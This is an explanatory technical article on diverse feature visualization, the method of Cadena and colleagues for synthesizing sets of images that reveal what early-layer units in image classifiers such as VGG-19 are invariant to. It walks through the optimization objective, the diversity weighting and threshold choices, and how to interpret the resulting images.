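# Diverse feature visualizations and the invariances they reveal in early layers of deep neural networks

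## Why one best image cannot show what a unit ignores

A feature visualization is an image synthesized to drive one unit of an artificial neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers who study the internals of image-recognition networks use such images to give units short descriptions, such as "curve detector" or "fur texture". Diverse feature visualization produces a batch of images that all drive the same unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. The differences show which changes to an image have little effect on the unit's response. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) developed a version of this technique for the early layers of image classifiers in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. They were motivated by two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of mammals, which are still the easiest way to see what a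 single image leaves out.

### Units, channels and receptive fields

The networks discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers, each made of many small units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually replaces a negative total with zero, a step called rectification. The result is the unit's activation. The network applies each set of weights at every position in the image. The units that share a set of weights form a channel, or feature map, so each unit is one channel at one position.

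A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect it. The term comes from physiology, where it means the region of the retina where light can influence a cell's firing. In a network, receptive fields grow with depth. If every layer takes input from 3 × 3 neighborhoods, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 × 5, and one in the third on 7 × 7.

To find out what a unit ignores, a visualization should target that unit rather than its whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the two as separate objectives and uses the channel for most of its images. Convolution guarantees that when a pattern moves across the image, the high activation moves with it to a neighboring unit of the same channel. This does not establish whether any single unit responds equally to the pattern at different positions. An image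 that maximizes the whole channel must activate units at every position at once, so, as Cadena and colleagues point out, it is shift-invariant by construction and cannot reveal whether one unit is.

### Activation maximization

The standard way to find a unit's best image is activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, set out as an optimization problem. Write h(x) for the activation of the unit when the network receives image x. The task is to find

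x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, roughly the overall contrast of the image. Without a limit on the norm, the problem would often have no solution, because doubling the contrast doubles the activation of many units. The search starts from random noise. Each step computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the activation would rise as each pixel got brighter, then moves the image slightly along the gradient and rescales it to the fixed norm. The steps repeat until the activation stops rising. The network's weights stay frozen during the search.

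If a unit only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, its best image can be calculated without a search. The sum w·x equals ‖w‖‖x‖ times the cosine of the angle between the weights w and the image x, so at a fixed norm the best image is proportional to w. The response to any other image of that norm is the maximum response multiplied by that cosine. The best image therefore describes the unit almost completely, since it determines the response to every other image up to a scale and a constant. But the image does not show that the unit only takes a weighted sum, so one has to know that already.

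Deeper units are not weighted sums of pixels, so the search could in principle end at different images from different starts. Erhan and colleagues tested this with nine random starts per unit, in small non-convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which the researchers called surprising. They concluded that the response seemed to have a single peak, and that an image of this peak characterizes the unit's behavior well.

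The first half of that conclusion may well hold for many units, but the second half does not follow from it. A full description of a unit includes both its selectivity, the set of image features that drive it strongly, and its invariance, the set of changes one can make to a strongly driving image while the activation stays high. Invariance is often only approximate, with the activation dropping slightly as the image changes. Finding the image that produces the highest activation does not show whether the activation falls sharply with every change to that image or stays nearly as high under some of them.

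### Simple and complex cells

The classic example of such a ridge comes from Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*. They recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex of forty anesthetized cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. Of 303 cells, they classified 233 as simple and 70 as complex.

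A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions divided by straight boundaries. The effects of light add up within a region, and the two kinds of region oppose each other, so a map made with small spots can predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell will respond to other shapes. The best stationary stimulus for many of these cells was a narrow slit of light that just covered the central region. Tilting the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it, and the slit's position was also critical.

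Complex cells were just as selective for orientation but far less sensitive to position. One had a receptive field spanning about 16 degrees of the visual field and responded to a vertical edge nearly anywhere along that span. Its response still depended on which side of the edge was lit. It fired as the stimulus came on when the light was on the left, and as the stimulus went off when the light was on the right. Maps made with small spots were little use for such cells, so Hubel and Wiesel had to find effective stimuli by trial and error, and they warned that this risked over- or underestimating the complexity of the most effective stimulus. They also conceded that some of the cells they had classed as simple might have shown complex properties with further study, which means an invariance can go unnoticed when nobody has tested the variation that would reveal it.

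Hubel and Wiesel tentatively proposed that a complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells with the same orientation and staggered positions. An edge anywhere in the combined area excites at least one of these simple cells, which then excites the complex cell. They found this odd because cells had become steadily more selective up to this stage, while the complex cell was less selective about position than the simple cells that feed it. They suggested that an animal has to recognize a form wherever it falls on the retina, and that keeping a separate detector for each position would be wasteful. On this view, tolerating changes in position is a large part of the complex cell's function.

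### A cell that ignores phase completely

To turn this into arithmetic one needs a standard stimulus. A Gabor patch is a set of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out toward the edges under a bell-shaped window. For vertical stripes of period p, its brightness relative to the gray background is

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) · cos(2πx/p + φ).

The phase φ sets where the light and dark bars fall inside the window. Changing it by 90° slides the stripes by a quarter of a period, and changing it by 180° swaps light and dark. A simple cell's weights also look much like a Gabor patch, so one can model the cell as a Gabor filter (a weighted sum whose weights form a Gabor patch) followed by rectification. If the filter and patch have the same orientation and period, and the window covers a few stripes, the filter's output is very nearly proportional to the cosine of their phase difference.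 A simple cell with preferred phase 0° therefore responds as max(0, cos φ), with its full response at 0°, 71% of that at 45°, and no response from 90° to 270°.

The usual idealization of a complex cell is the energy model of Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*. They wanted a motion detector whose output would stay steady while a striped pattern drifted past, and a single linear filter cannot deliver this, since its output swings between positive and negative as the stripes move through its receptive field. Their solution was to take two filters that are identical except for a phase difference of 90°, square both outputs and add them. Their filters extended over time as well as space, but the algebra is the same for a still image. If the patch has contrast A, the two filters give A cos φ and A sin φ, and the energy is

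E = (A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A²(cos²φ + sin²φ) = A².

The model responds identically to every phase, but it is still selective because its response depends on contrast, orientation and stripe width.

### A cell that ignores phase almost completely

The energy model needs two perfectly matched filters and exact squaring. Hubel and Wiesel's style of pooling is cruder and closer to what a convolutional network can easily build, which is a few rectified filters in one layer and a unit in the next layer that adds their outputs.

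A unit might sum four rectified filters with preferred phases 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each with weight 1. For a patch with phase φ between 0° and 90°, only the first two filters are active, and the sum is cos φ + sin φ. This is 1 at 0°, rises to 1.414 at 45°, and falls back to 1 at 90°. The pattern repeats in the other three quarters of the circle, so the weakest phase gives 1/1.414, or 71%, of the maximum. With eight filters spaced 45° apart, the sum ranges from 2.414 to 2.613, and the weakest phase gives 92% of the maximum.

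| Response, as % of the cell's own maximum | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | 100 | 92 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Pool of four filters | 71 | 92 | 100 | 71 | 71 |
| Pool of eight filters | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Energy model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With equal weights, the pool of four has four equally good phases, at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. But neither a brain nor training is likely to produce exactly equal weights. Suppose the filters at 0° and 90° have weight 1.05 and the other two keep weight 1. The peak at 45° rises to 1.485, the peaks at 135° and 315° reach 1.450, and the peak at 225° stays at 1.414. The cell now has a single best phase, but its weakest phases still give 67% of the maximum, so its behavior has hardly changed.

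Activation maximization produces a Gabor patch at phase 0° for the simple cell and one at phase 45° for the complex cell (the uneven pool). Both images are single striped patches with a definite orientation and bar position. Neither shows that sliding the stripes by half a period would silence the simple cell but leave the complex cell at 95% of its maximum. Someone who had only these two images would probably describe both cells as responding to "a bar at this angle in this place", which is wrong about place for the complex cell.

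### Why starting again may not help

One remedy is to run the search many times from different noise and compare the results, but whether this works depends on the cell. In the energy model, the gradient always points toward a stronger patch at the image's current phase. The search therefore sharpens the stripes without shifting them, and each result keeps the random phase it started with. Random starts reveal the invariance here because the invariance is perfect.

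Once the ridge slopes even slightly, the search follows it. In the uneven pool of four, all starts in the same quarter of the circle reach the same peak, so a hundred starts yield at most four different images and none of the phases between them. Keeping only the strongest result, as Erhan and colleagues did for each unit, leaves just the patch at 45°. Cadena and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own pooling model, which stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase. Four of the six images they obtained were the same best image. The other two hint that the model also responds strongly to other images, but six images that mostly coincide show little of the full circle of acceptable phases.

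*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, reports that beyond toy models, too, searches from different random images often converge to similar results. This agreement is evidence that the optimizer is reliable, but only weak evidence that the unit is narrow, because a reliable optimizer can keep finding the same maximum even when many different images activate the unit almost as strongly. To find those other images, the search can also reward images for differing from one another, which slightly lowers their activation.

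We can then ask what units in the early layers of real networks ignore, and whether short descriptions of them, such as "detects a curve", are accurate. Phase is a natural candidate given the cortex, but it may not be the only one, and some networks may not ignore it. The different images that activate a unit may show that its description was right but too narrow, as with a complex cell that responds to a bar anywhere in its receptive field. If the images have no evident common description, the short description was wrong, and the unit may be what researchers call polysemantic.

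## Setting up a search for strong but different images

Six runs of activation maximization are six separate searches, and the result of one has no effect on the others. Cadena and colleagues run a single search over the whole set instead. They start with n images, x₁ to xₙ, and change them together to maximize

L = Σ h(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sums run over the n images and the minimum over all pairs of different images.

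The activation term, Σ h(xᵢ), adds up one unit's responses to all the images. The prior term, α Σ log P(xᵢ), uses the probability P that a statistical model of photographs gives each image, and it is higher for images that look like pieces of photographs than for noise. The diversity term, λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ), depends only on the distance d between the two most similar images, so it is large only if all the images differ from one another.

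The diversity weight λ sets how much total activation can be traded for a larger smallest distance between images. At λ = 2, ignoring the prior, L rises with any change that increases the smallest distance by 1 and lowers total activation by less than 2. At λ = 0, the objective splits into a separate search for each image. Choosing an intermediate value requires a separate procedure. The entire loss of activation can fall on one image, so a set with a high total can still contain an image with weak activation.

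### The procedure

With the settings of Cadena and colleagues, the search for one unit and one value of λ runs as follows.

1. Pick a unit and make every image exactly the size of its receptive field.
2. Fill six images with white noise, which means an independent random value for every pixel, and scale each image to half the average norm of photograph patches of that size.
3. Run the images through the network. Record the unit's activation for each image, along with all the activations in the preceding convolutional layer.
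4. Compute the 15 distances between the six sets of preceding-layer activations, and keep the smallest.
5. Compute log P for each image, multiply by α = 0.0005, and add everything up to get L.
6. Compute the gradient of L for every pixel of all six images, and divide each spatial frequency in it by the square root of that frequency.
7. Move the images one step with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each pixel to its recent gradients, at a learning rate of 0.1. Bring the images back to the fixed norm.
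8. Repeat from step 3 until L stops rising, for at most 1,000 steps.

Most of these settings affect what the finished set can show.

### One unit, one patch, one level of contrast

The search targets a single unit because optimizing a whole channel would impose the invariance under study. Optimizing a whole channel can also hide what a unit responds to. Cadena and colleagues describe a unit in VGG-19, an image classifier, that responds to a circular pattern in the top right of its receptive field, with rays pointing toward the bottom left. They also optimized a larger image so that every crop of it would activate this unit, which is close to maximizing the channel. The result looked like a field of oriented edges with no circle, because a pattern that has to be in one particular place cannot fill an image in which every crop must work. Someone who saw only the larger image would probably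 have called this unit an edge detector.

When an image is the size of the receptive field, the layer has exactly one position, so each image yields one activation. A larger image would undermine the diversity term, because the search could increase the distance between two images by filling the margins with content that cannot affect the unit.

Activation maximization already needs a fixed norm, which also limits the diversity term, because doubling the contrast of two images would roughly double the distance between them. Cadena and colleagues measure the norm relative to the average color of ImageNet, the labeled photographs used to train VGG-19. As a rule of thumb, they chose half the norm of natural patches because the synthesized patterns tend to gather in the center of the patch. This is reasonable because the norm grows with the square root of the area covered. A pattern with ordinary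 photographic contrast over a quarter of the patch, and flat gray elsewhere, has half the norm of a full patch. At the full norm, the same pattern would have twice the contrast of a photograph. Because the norm is fixed, the set of images cannot show whether the unit tolerates changes in overall contrast.

Six images are enough to sample one circular property, such as phase, every 60°. A unit with several independent tolerances requires more. Sampling two independent phases at the same spacing would take 36 images, so six can show that both phases vary but not that every combination strongly activates the unit.

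### Distance in the preceding layer

Some earlier methods compared images pixel by pixel, as Nguyen and colleagues report. But pixel distance treats a moved edge and a sprinkling of faint noise as equally large differences if the pixel values change by the same total amount. Cadena and colleagues wanted differences in "perceptually interesting image properties", so they compare the activations that two images produce in the convolutional layer just before the unit. If aᵢ is the list of all those activations for image xᵢ, across every position and channel, the distance is

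d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖.

When no pooling step lies between the two layers, the unit computes max(0, w·a + b), where w is its weights and b is a constant. Changing a in any direction perpendicular to w leaves the response unchanged. The search therefore pushes the six lists apart mainly in these directions, within the limits of what an actual image can produce.

The distance therefore leaves out anything the earlier layers have discarded. If every unit in the preceding layer were insensitive to phase, two striped patches with opposite phases would have distance zero, and the diversity term would not separate them, even though the unit being visualized is invariant to phase. A kind of variation may be missing from the finished set because the unit is selective about it or because the preceding layer does not represent it.

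Even when two patches produce different outputs in the layer, the distance between those outputs can be misleading. In the pool of four rectified filters from the previous section, with preferred phases 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, a patch at phase 0° produces the outputs (1, 0, 0, 0), one at 90° produces (0, 1, 0, 0), and one at 180° produces (0, 0, 1, 0). Any two of these lists are 1.41 apart. In pixels, on a scale where patches with opposite phases are 2 apart, patches a quarter of a period apart are 1.41 apart. Rectification removes the negative outputs that would distinguish opposite phases from phases a quarter of a period apart, so the diversity term rewards swapping light and dark no more than sliding the stripes by a quarter of a period.

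The distance also includes activations to which the unit gives almost no weight. If a unit depends only on the middle of its receptive field, the search can make images differ by putting unrelated patterns in the corners. This invariance is genuine but uninformative, and it can mislead a viewer who takes the corners for part of the feature. *Feature Visualization*, which uses a different diversity term, reports a related problem where pushing images to differ adds unrelated artifacts such as eyes.

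### Why the smallest distance and not the average

Two obvious ways to turn 15 distances into one number have been studied in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. *Measuring Diversity* (Parreño, Álvarez-Valdés and Martí, 2020) describes them as the two most popular models of diversity. MaxSum picks the set with the largest total distance, which is also the largest average distance when the number of items is fixed. MaxMin picks the set whose two closest members are as far apart as possible. *Discrete diversity and dispersion maximization*, by Martí, Martínez-Gavara and colleagues, traces both to a 1988 paper by Kuby about where to place facilities on a network.

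Cadena and colleagues chose the smallest distance because a high average does not guarantee that the images cover everything the unit tolerates. Suppose a unit tolerates changes in one property, such as the size of a circle, over a range scaled from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the difference in that property. If three images sit at each end, 9 of the 15 pairs are 1 apart and the other 6 are 0 apart, for an average of 0.60. Six evenly spaced images, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, average only 0.47. The average is therefore higher for two groups of identical images, even though neither group shows that the unit responds to medium-sized circles. The smallest distance is higher for the evenly spaced images, at 0.2 compared with 0 for the two groups. Larger sets have the same problem with the average, which approaches 1/2 for two equal groups at the ends and 1/3 for even spacing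 as the number of images grows.

Cadena and colleagues make the argument with a different example, the energy model, whose acceptable phases form a full circle. Their claim about the average distance does not hold as stated. They say it is greatest when all the images sit at two phases 180° apart, and that even spacing gives a smaller average for more than four images.

| Six images | Two piles of three | Evenly spaced |
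|---|---|---|
| Range from 0 to 1, average distance | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Range from 0 to 1, smallest distance | 0 | 0.20 |
| Circle of radius 1, average straight-line distance | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| Circle of radius 1, average squared distance | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Circle of radius 1, average angle | 108° | 108° |
| Circle of radius 1, smallest straight-line distance | 0 | 1.00 |

Straight-line distance is the natural way to compare pixels. Every phase φ of a striped patch is a sum of two fixed patches a quarter of a period apart, weighted by cos φ and sin φ, so the phases lie on a circle in the space of images. Between evenly spaced phases, six pairs are 1 apart, six are 1.73 apart and three are 2 apart, which averages 1.49. The two piles average only 1.20. If one measures the angle between phases instead, the two layouts have the same average. The paper gives 90° as the average for the two piles, which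 is right only if one also pairs each image with itself. With those pairs included, the evenly spaced images average 90° too.

Ties also occur for general distributions of points, not just for six images. *Geodesic distance Riesz energy on the sphere* (Bilyk and Dai, 2016) identifies which distributions of points on a circle or sphere have the largest average distance. For straight-line distance, only an even spread maximizes the average, a result the paper credits to earlier work by Björck. For squared distance, every distribution whose center of mass lies at the center of the circle ties for the maximum, and for the angle, every distribution that looks the same after a half turn does. Two opposite piles are the unique best layout only for higher powers, such as the square of the angle.

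The smallest distance is still the better choice. The argument holds for the many tolerances that have limits. Where an even spread and two piles tie on average distance, a search that maximizes the average has no preference for the even spread. When the distance comes from the preceding layer, the average can also favor duplicates on a circle. In the pool of four filters, six evenly spaced phases starting at 0° have an average distance of 1.18 between their lists of filter outputs. Placing two images at 0°, two at 90°, one at 180° and one at 270° raises the average to 1.23 but lowers the smallest distance from 0.71 to 0.

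Using the smallest distance makes the search harder. Martí and colleagues suggest that MaxMin has drawn less attention than MaxSum because its search landscape is flat, so many changes to a set leave the score unchanged. The image search has a milder form of this problem. At each step, the diversity term contributes a gradient only to the two closest images, while the other four move under the activation and prior terms alone. Once the closest pair has moved apart, another pair becomes the closest and is pushed apart next. The set spreads out through many small steps and may still be uneven when the search stops.

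### Starting from noise without ending in noise

Independent noise gives the six images the different starting points the method needs. If the images started identical, the activation and prior terms would move them in the same way, and the diversity term would have no particular direction to separate them in.

The search also has to avoid ending in noise. Plain gradient ascent on pixels tends to produce fine, high-frequency patterns that drive a unit strongly but look like nothing in a photograph. *Feature Visualization* attributes these patterns partly to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, since both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The gradient can be written as a sum of striped patterns of different widths. Cadena and colleagues weaken the finer stripes by dividing the component at each frequency f by √f, so stripes sixteen times finer are divided by a number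 four times as large.

Rescaling the gradient in this way is called preconditioning. It leaves the peaks of the objective in place, so fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently points toward it, but it changes the path of the search and can therefore change which peak the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also favors smoother images. These effects are hard to tell apart with a limit of 1,000 steps, since a slow-forming pattern may not have time to appear. The lack of fine detail in a finished set is therefore weak evidence that the unit does not respond to it.

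Randomly transforming the image before each optimization step, another common remedy, is unsuitable here. *Feature Visualization* does this for most of its images, shifting them by up to 16 pixels and slightly rotating and rescaling them. This removes fragile noise patterns, but it would also remove any pattern that has to sit in an exact place. Every image in the set would then tolerate shifts, whether or not the unit does. The procedure of Cadena and colleagues does not include these transformations.

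### What the image prior adds

The remaining safeguard against noise is the prior term. Cadena and colleagues take their model of photographs from Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*. This network predicts each pixel from the pixels above it and to its left, and multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of the whole image:

P(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

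PixelCNN++ directly computes the probability of an image patch of any size, which many other image-generating models cannot readily do. This probability changes smoothly with the pixel values, so the search can follow its gradient.

The log P term affects L even with a weight of 0.0005, because log P adds up a contribution from every color value in the image and is therefore a large negative number. Salimans and colleagues report that −log P averages 2.92 bits per color value on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs. A patch 24 pixels wide has 24 × 24 × 3 = 1,728 color values. At about 3 bits each, log P is roughly −3,600 in natural logarithms, and the weighted term is −1.8. Making the patch less probable by one more bit per value would lower L by another 0.6. The prior has more influence on units with small activations. Cadena and colleagues set α by looking at the images from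 a trial experiment and kept the same value throughout.

Short-range structure accounts for most of this model's score. Salimans and colleagues restricted one version to predicting each pixel from a small block of neighbors, 15 pixels wide and 8 high, and the score worsened only from 2.92 to 3.03 bits. The pictures it generated had no overall structure. Early-layer units have small receptive fields, so visualizing them mostly requires a model of how neighboring pixels go together. Such a model is also less likely to add whole objects to the images than one that captures what animals and faces look like.

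The match to the patches is still imperfect, because the model learned from small pictures of whole objects, while a receptive field covers a small piece of a much larger photograph. Cadena and colleagues write that they used a version trained on "Cifar-100", but this is probably a slip, since the only pretrained model in OpenAI's *pixel-cnn++* (2016), the code release they cite, is for CIFAR-10.

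*Feature Visualization* warns that with a learned prior, it may be unclear whether parts of an image come from the network under study or from the prior. For example, if a unit in an early layer responds to a short edge, the prior may favor extending that edge across the patch, because edges in photographs tend to continue. All six images would then show a long contour that the unit does not need. The prior can also hide changes that the unit tolerates. A unit may respond as strongly to a color combination that hardly ever occurs in photographs as it does to common ones, but the prior term penalizes any image that contains the rare combination. The set therefore shows only the changes that the unit tolerates among images that look fairly natural.

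## Deciding how much difference to demand

No single value of the diversity weight λ suits every unit, because λ weights distance against activation and the scale of both varies from unit to unit. If one unit's activations are ten times as large as another's for the same images, λ has to be about ten times as large to produce the same set. Cadena and colleagues therefore repeat the search eleven times for each unit, doubling λ each time from 0.02 to 20.48. They keep the set from the largest λ at which the average activation of the six images is above a threshold.

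The threshold is a percentage of the unit's maximum activation. It is 80% for a model complex cell and 90% for units in VGG-19 and in ResNet-50, a classifier with connections that skip over some layers. Cadena and colleagues chose these numbers by inspecting curves and images, and they give no calculation that favors 90% over 85% or 95%. The maximum is the activation that the images reach in the search at λ = 0. If that search stops short of the unit's true peak, the threshold is a lower percentage of the true peak than the stated 80% or 90%.

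### The test on a model complex cell

Cadena and colleagues first tried the sweep on their pooling model, whose invariance they already knew, before applying it to trained networks. At λ = 0, four of the six images coincided, but at λ = 2 the six phases spread evenly around the circle. Above λ = 2, the diversity term outweighed the activation term, and the set included images that did not fit the cell.

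In the same sweep on a simple cell, activation falls as soon as the images move apart, while the complex cell's images can move a long way around the circle before their average activation drops much.

The test is good evidence that the search works, because it found phases that random starts had missed. It is weaker evidence for the 80% threshold, which Cadena and colleagues chose to match the range of responses this cell gives to different phases. For a unit in a trained network, nobody knows that range beforehand. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, since the stated rule uses the average activation of the set but the plot for the model cells shows the minimum.

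### Working through a sweep by hand

A simplified sweep shows that the choice between average and minimum can change the result. The sweep uses the equal-weight pool of four rectified filters and a simple cell, and the search can change only the phases of six striped patches. It omits the prior and measures distance in pixels so that patches with opposite phases are 2 apart.

The best layout for the pool puts one image on each of two opposite peaks and a pair of images around each of the other two. If the images in a pair are s degrees apart, then

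total activation = √2 · (2 + 4 cos(s/2)), and smallest distance = 2 sin(s/2).

The sum of the activation and λ times the distance is largest when tan(s/2) = λ/(2√2). The gap s therefore grows with λ until it reaches 60°, where the six phases are evenly spaced around the circle. The table gives the best layout for each cell at four values of λ from the sweep, with activations as a percentage of each cell's maximum.

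| λ | Pool: smallest gap | Pool: average | Pool: weakest | Simple cell: smallest gap | Simple cell: average | Simple cell: weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 25° | 98% | 98% | 2° | 100% | 100% |
| 1.28 | 49° | 94% | 91% | 4° | 99% | 98% |
| 2.56 | 60° | 91% | 87% | 9° | 97% | 93% |
| 5.12 | 60° | 91% | 87% | 60° | 33% | 0% |

For the pool, the even set averages 91% of the maximum, but its weakest images reach only 87%. The set passes a rule that requires an average of 90%, and also one that requires at least 85% from every image. If every image had to reach 90%, the set would fail and the researcher would have to go back to λ = 1.28.

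The stricter rule narrows the spread here, but the set at λ = 1.28 still has phases from all around the circle. For other units, it could hide an invariance completely. Suppose a unit gives its full response to a light bar and 88% of that to a dark bar in the same place. A set with three images of each averages 94%, so a rule that requires an average of 90% allows both. A rule that requires 90% from every image excludes the dark bars, and the unit then appears selective for light bars. Lowering that threshold to 85% allows the dark bars again, so whether the invariance is reported depends partly on the threshold.

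A threshold on the average activation has the opposite weakness. If five images reach the maximum and one reaches only 40%, the average is still 90%. At the 80% threshold, a set of six could pass even if one image didn't activate the unit at all, provided the other five reached the maximum. A viewer could mistake that image for one the unit responds to, so a set chosen by its average needs the activation printed under each image.

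In the simple cell's last row, doubling λ from 2.56 to 5.12 lowers the average from 97% to 33%, with half the images at zero. A finer sweep would fill only part of this gap. It would find clusters with neighboring images up to about 16° apart, averaging 89%, but at higher λ the best layout is the even spread. No value of λ produces a set in between, because a cluster or the even spread always has a higher weighted sum.

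One way to avoid such jumps is to keep the two goals separate. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) look for images that are far from a reference image but keep a unit's activation close to its level for the reference. Instead of adding the two scores, they rank images by Pareto fronts. An image is on the best front if no other image does at least as well on both scores and better on one. This removes the need to choose λ, but researchers still have to decide how much activation an image can lose and still count as invariant. For 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the invariant images lost 34% of the activation on average. Tausani and colleagues call this a minor drop, though a 90% rule would reject a set with that average.

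### Reading a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve shows relative activation on the horizontal axis and the smallest distance between images on the vertical axis, with one point for each λ. The point for λ = 0 is at the lower right, where activation is high and the images are similar. As λ grows, the points for a tolerant unit rise steeply and move only slightly left. Once the images differ in all the ways the unit tolerates, the curve bends sharply left. For a selective unit, activation falls from the start and the curve rises little.

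λ also has a direct meaning on the curve. At the best set for a given λ, a further small increase δ in the smallest distance costs about λδ in total activation. A steep curve means that this price is low.

A sharp bend makes the exact threshold less important. If the curve bends at 93%, thresholds of 90% and 85% select nearly the same set, because giving up the extra activation adds hardly any distance. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, give a similar reason for requiring every image to produce at least 85% activation in mouse neurons. Without a bend, activation declines gradually and any threshold is arbitrary. Reporting how far an image can change for a given loss of activation is then more accurate than calling the unit invariant.

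Cadena and colleagues propose the smallest distance at the selected λ as a measure of a unit's invariance. This distance is hard to compare between layers because it is measured in the activations of the preceding layer, whose scale differs from layer to layer. Doubling λ at each step adds error even within a layer. One unit's selected set might be at 98% activation and another's at 91%, because the next λ would have taken both below 90%. It would be fairer to interpolate between neighboring points on each curve and compare the distances at exactly 90%.

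A badly chosen λ also shows in the images. If λ is too small, several images look almost the same, or they fall into a few groups around separate peaks. If it is too large, some images lose the feature that the others share, or the whole set breaks down into patterns with little structure. Cadena and colleagues show both problems for two units in a middle layer of VGG-19. The sets at λ = 2.56 are much more varied than those at λ = 0, but at λ = 10 activation has dropped a lot and the images have deteriorated.

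When λ is too large, the resulting images can look like evidence that a unit is polysemantic. To check, one can measure each image's activation and compare the set with one generated at half that λ. The diversity term probably produced the odd images if they activate the unit weakly, or if they disappear at the smaller λ while the others stay almost as varied.

### What to report with a set

Anyone publishing a set of images should report the threshold, whether it applies to the average or to every image, and the whole trade-off curve. The curve lets readers see what a different threshold would have selected.

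The number of images matters too, and a larger set sometimes passes where a smaller one fails. For the pool of four, six evenly spaced phases have a weakest response of 87%. Seven have a weakest response of 78% when their average is as high as possible, so they fail even the rule that every image must reach 85%. Eight phases 45° apart can all reach 92% and pass every rule above, because they fit around the pool's four peaks better than seven do. A real unit may have peaks that nobody knows about, so it is worth running the search with more than one set size before concluding that the unit rejects some change.

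Repeated runs help separate the unit's behavior from the optimizer's. In their supplement, Cadena and colleagues average three runs for each point on a curve, which smooths out some of the noise that comes from the smallest distance depending on a single pair of images. If separate runs reach the same activation and distance with different images, the unit probably tolerates more changes than one set can show. If they reach different distances at the same activation, some searches stopped before finding the most different images they could, and the runs with smaller distances underestimate the unit's tolerance.

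### What a 90% cut leaves out

A set of images that passes a 90% rule shows how the unit behaves near its peak activation, a level photographs may rarely produce. Ding and colleagues tested 41 million crops of photographs on a digital twin, a network that predicts the responses of neurons recorded in mouse visual cortex. Only 0.006% of the crops reached 85% of a neuron's maximum, and 0.17% exceeded 64%. Units in a classifier may behave differently, but their synthesized images also come from a search for extreme activations.

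Weaker activations still affect what a network does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each photograph. The 10% of photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 12% of its total effect in the first layer, compared with 39% in the last group of layers. The ranking uses a channel's mean activation over a whole photograph, so these figures do not translate directly into percentages of one unit's maximum. But they suggest that early channels have most of their effect on inputs that activate them moderately or weakly.

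Whether those inputs need a separate description depends on the unit. If the unit only takes a weighted sum, its best image already accounts for the weaker responses. Deeper units may respond weakly to things that their best image doesn't show. Oikarinen and Weng describe one late channel that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals, so a high activation threshold would show only the snow. Labels from *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that labels units automatically, have a similar problem. They fit the top 0.1% of images by activation well, but the top 1% and 5% begin to include quite different things. The paper describes this as partly expected because its image collection has few examples of each concept, so the change need not mean that a unit responds to several concepts.

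*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) warns that a high activation threshold can make a layer look uninterpretable when its lower activations are easy to describe, or interpretable when they are not. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that networks use activations of all sizes, but that the lowest range gets vague labels, such as "Sky OR Blue", that are similar for most units.

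Lowering the threshold of a diverse set would be a poor way to study the middle range. A weighted-sum unit's response follows the cosine of the angle between image and weights, so a response at 90% of the maximum requires 81% of the image's squared contrast to match the weights. The remaining 19% can be anything that leaves the sum unchanged. At 50% of the maximum, only 25% has to match. The diversity term would fill the other 75% with whatever makes the images most different, making the pattern that the unit detects hard to find.

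## Naming and measuring what varies across the images

Once the sweep has produced the final six images for a unit, someone has to identify what they have in common and how they differ. Two example units come from conv3_1, the first layer in VGG-19's third group of convolutional layers, where receptive fields are 24 pixels wide.

The unit from feature map 13 responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. Cadena and colleagues report that its response depends on the rough spacing and color of the grid lines but not on their position or angle, and that the background can be any color. They call such a unit a texture detector. The unit from feature map 22 responds to a circular form at a fixed position in the lower half of its receptive field, and the circle's size and color can vary. They call such a unit a shape detector, and they treat texture and shape detectors as the two ends of a spectrum.

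The circle's outline is a band whose brightness or color rises and falls like a wave across its width. The phase of this wave differs between the images, which changes both the circle's size and its color. Moving the wave outward by a quarter of its period makes the circle slightly larger, while half a period swaps light and dark, or one color and its opposite. The circle unit therefore tolerates changes in phase much as a complex cell does, but along a curved outline. Phase shifts can produce only a limited range of sizes, because the wave repeats after one full period.

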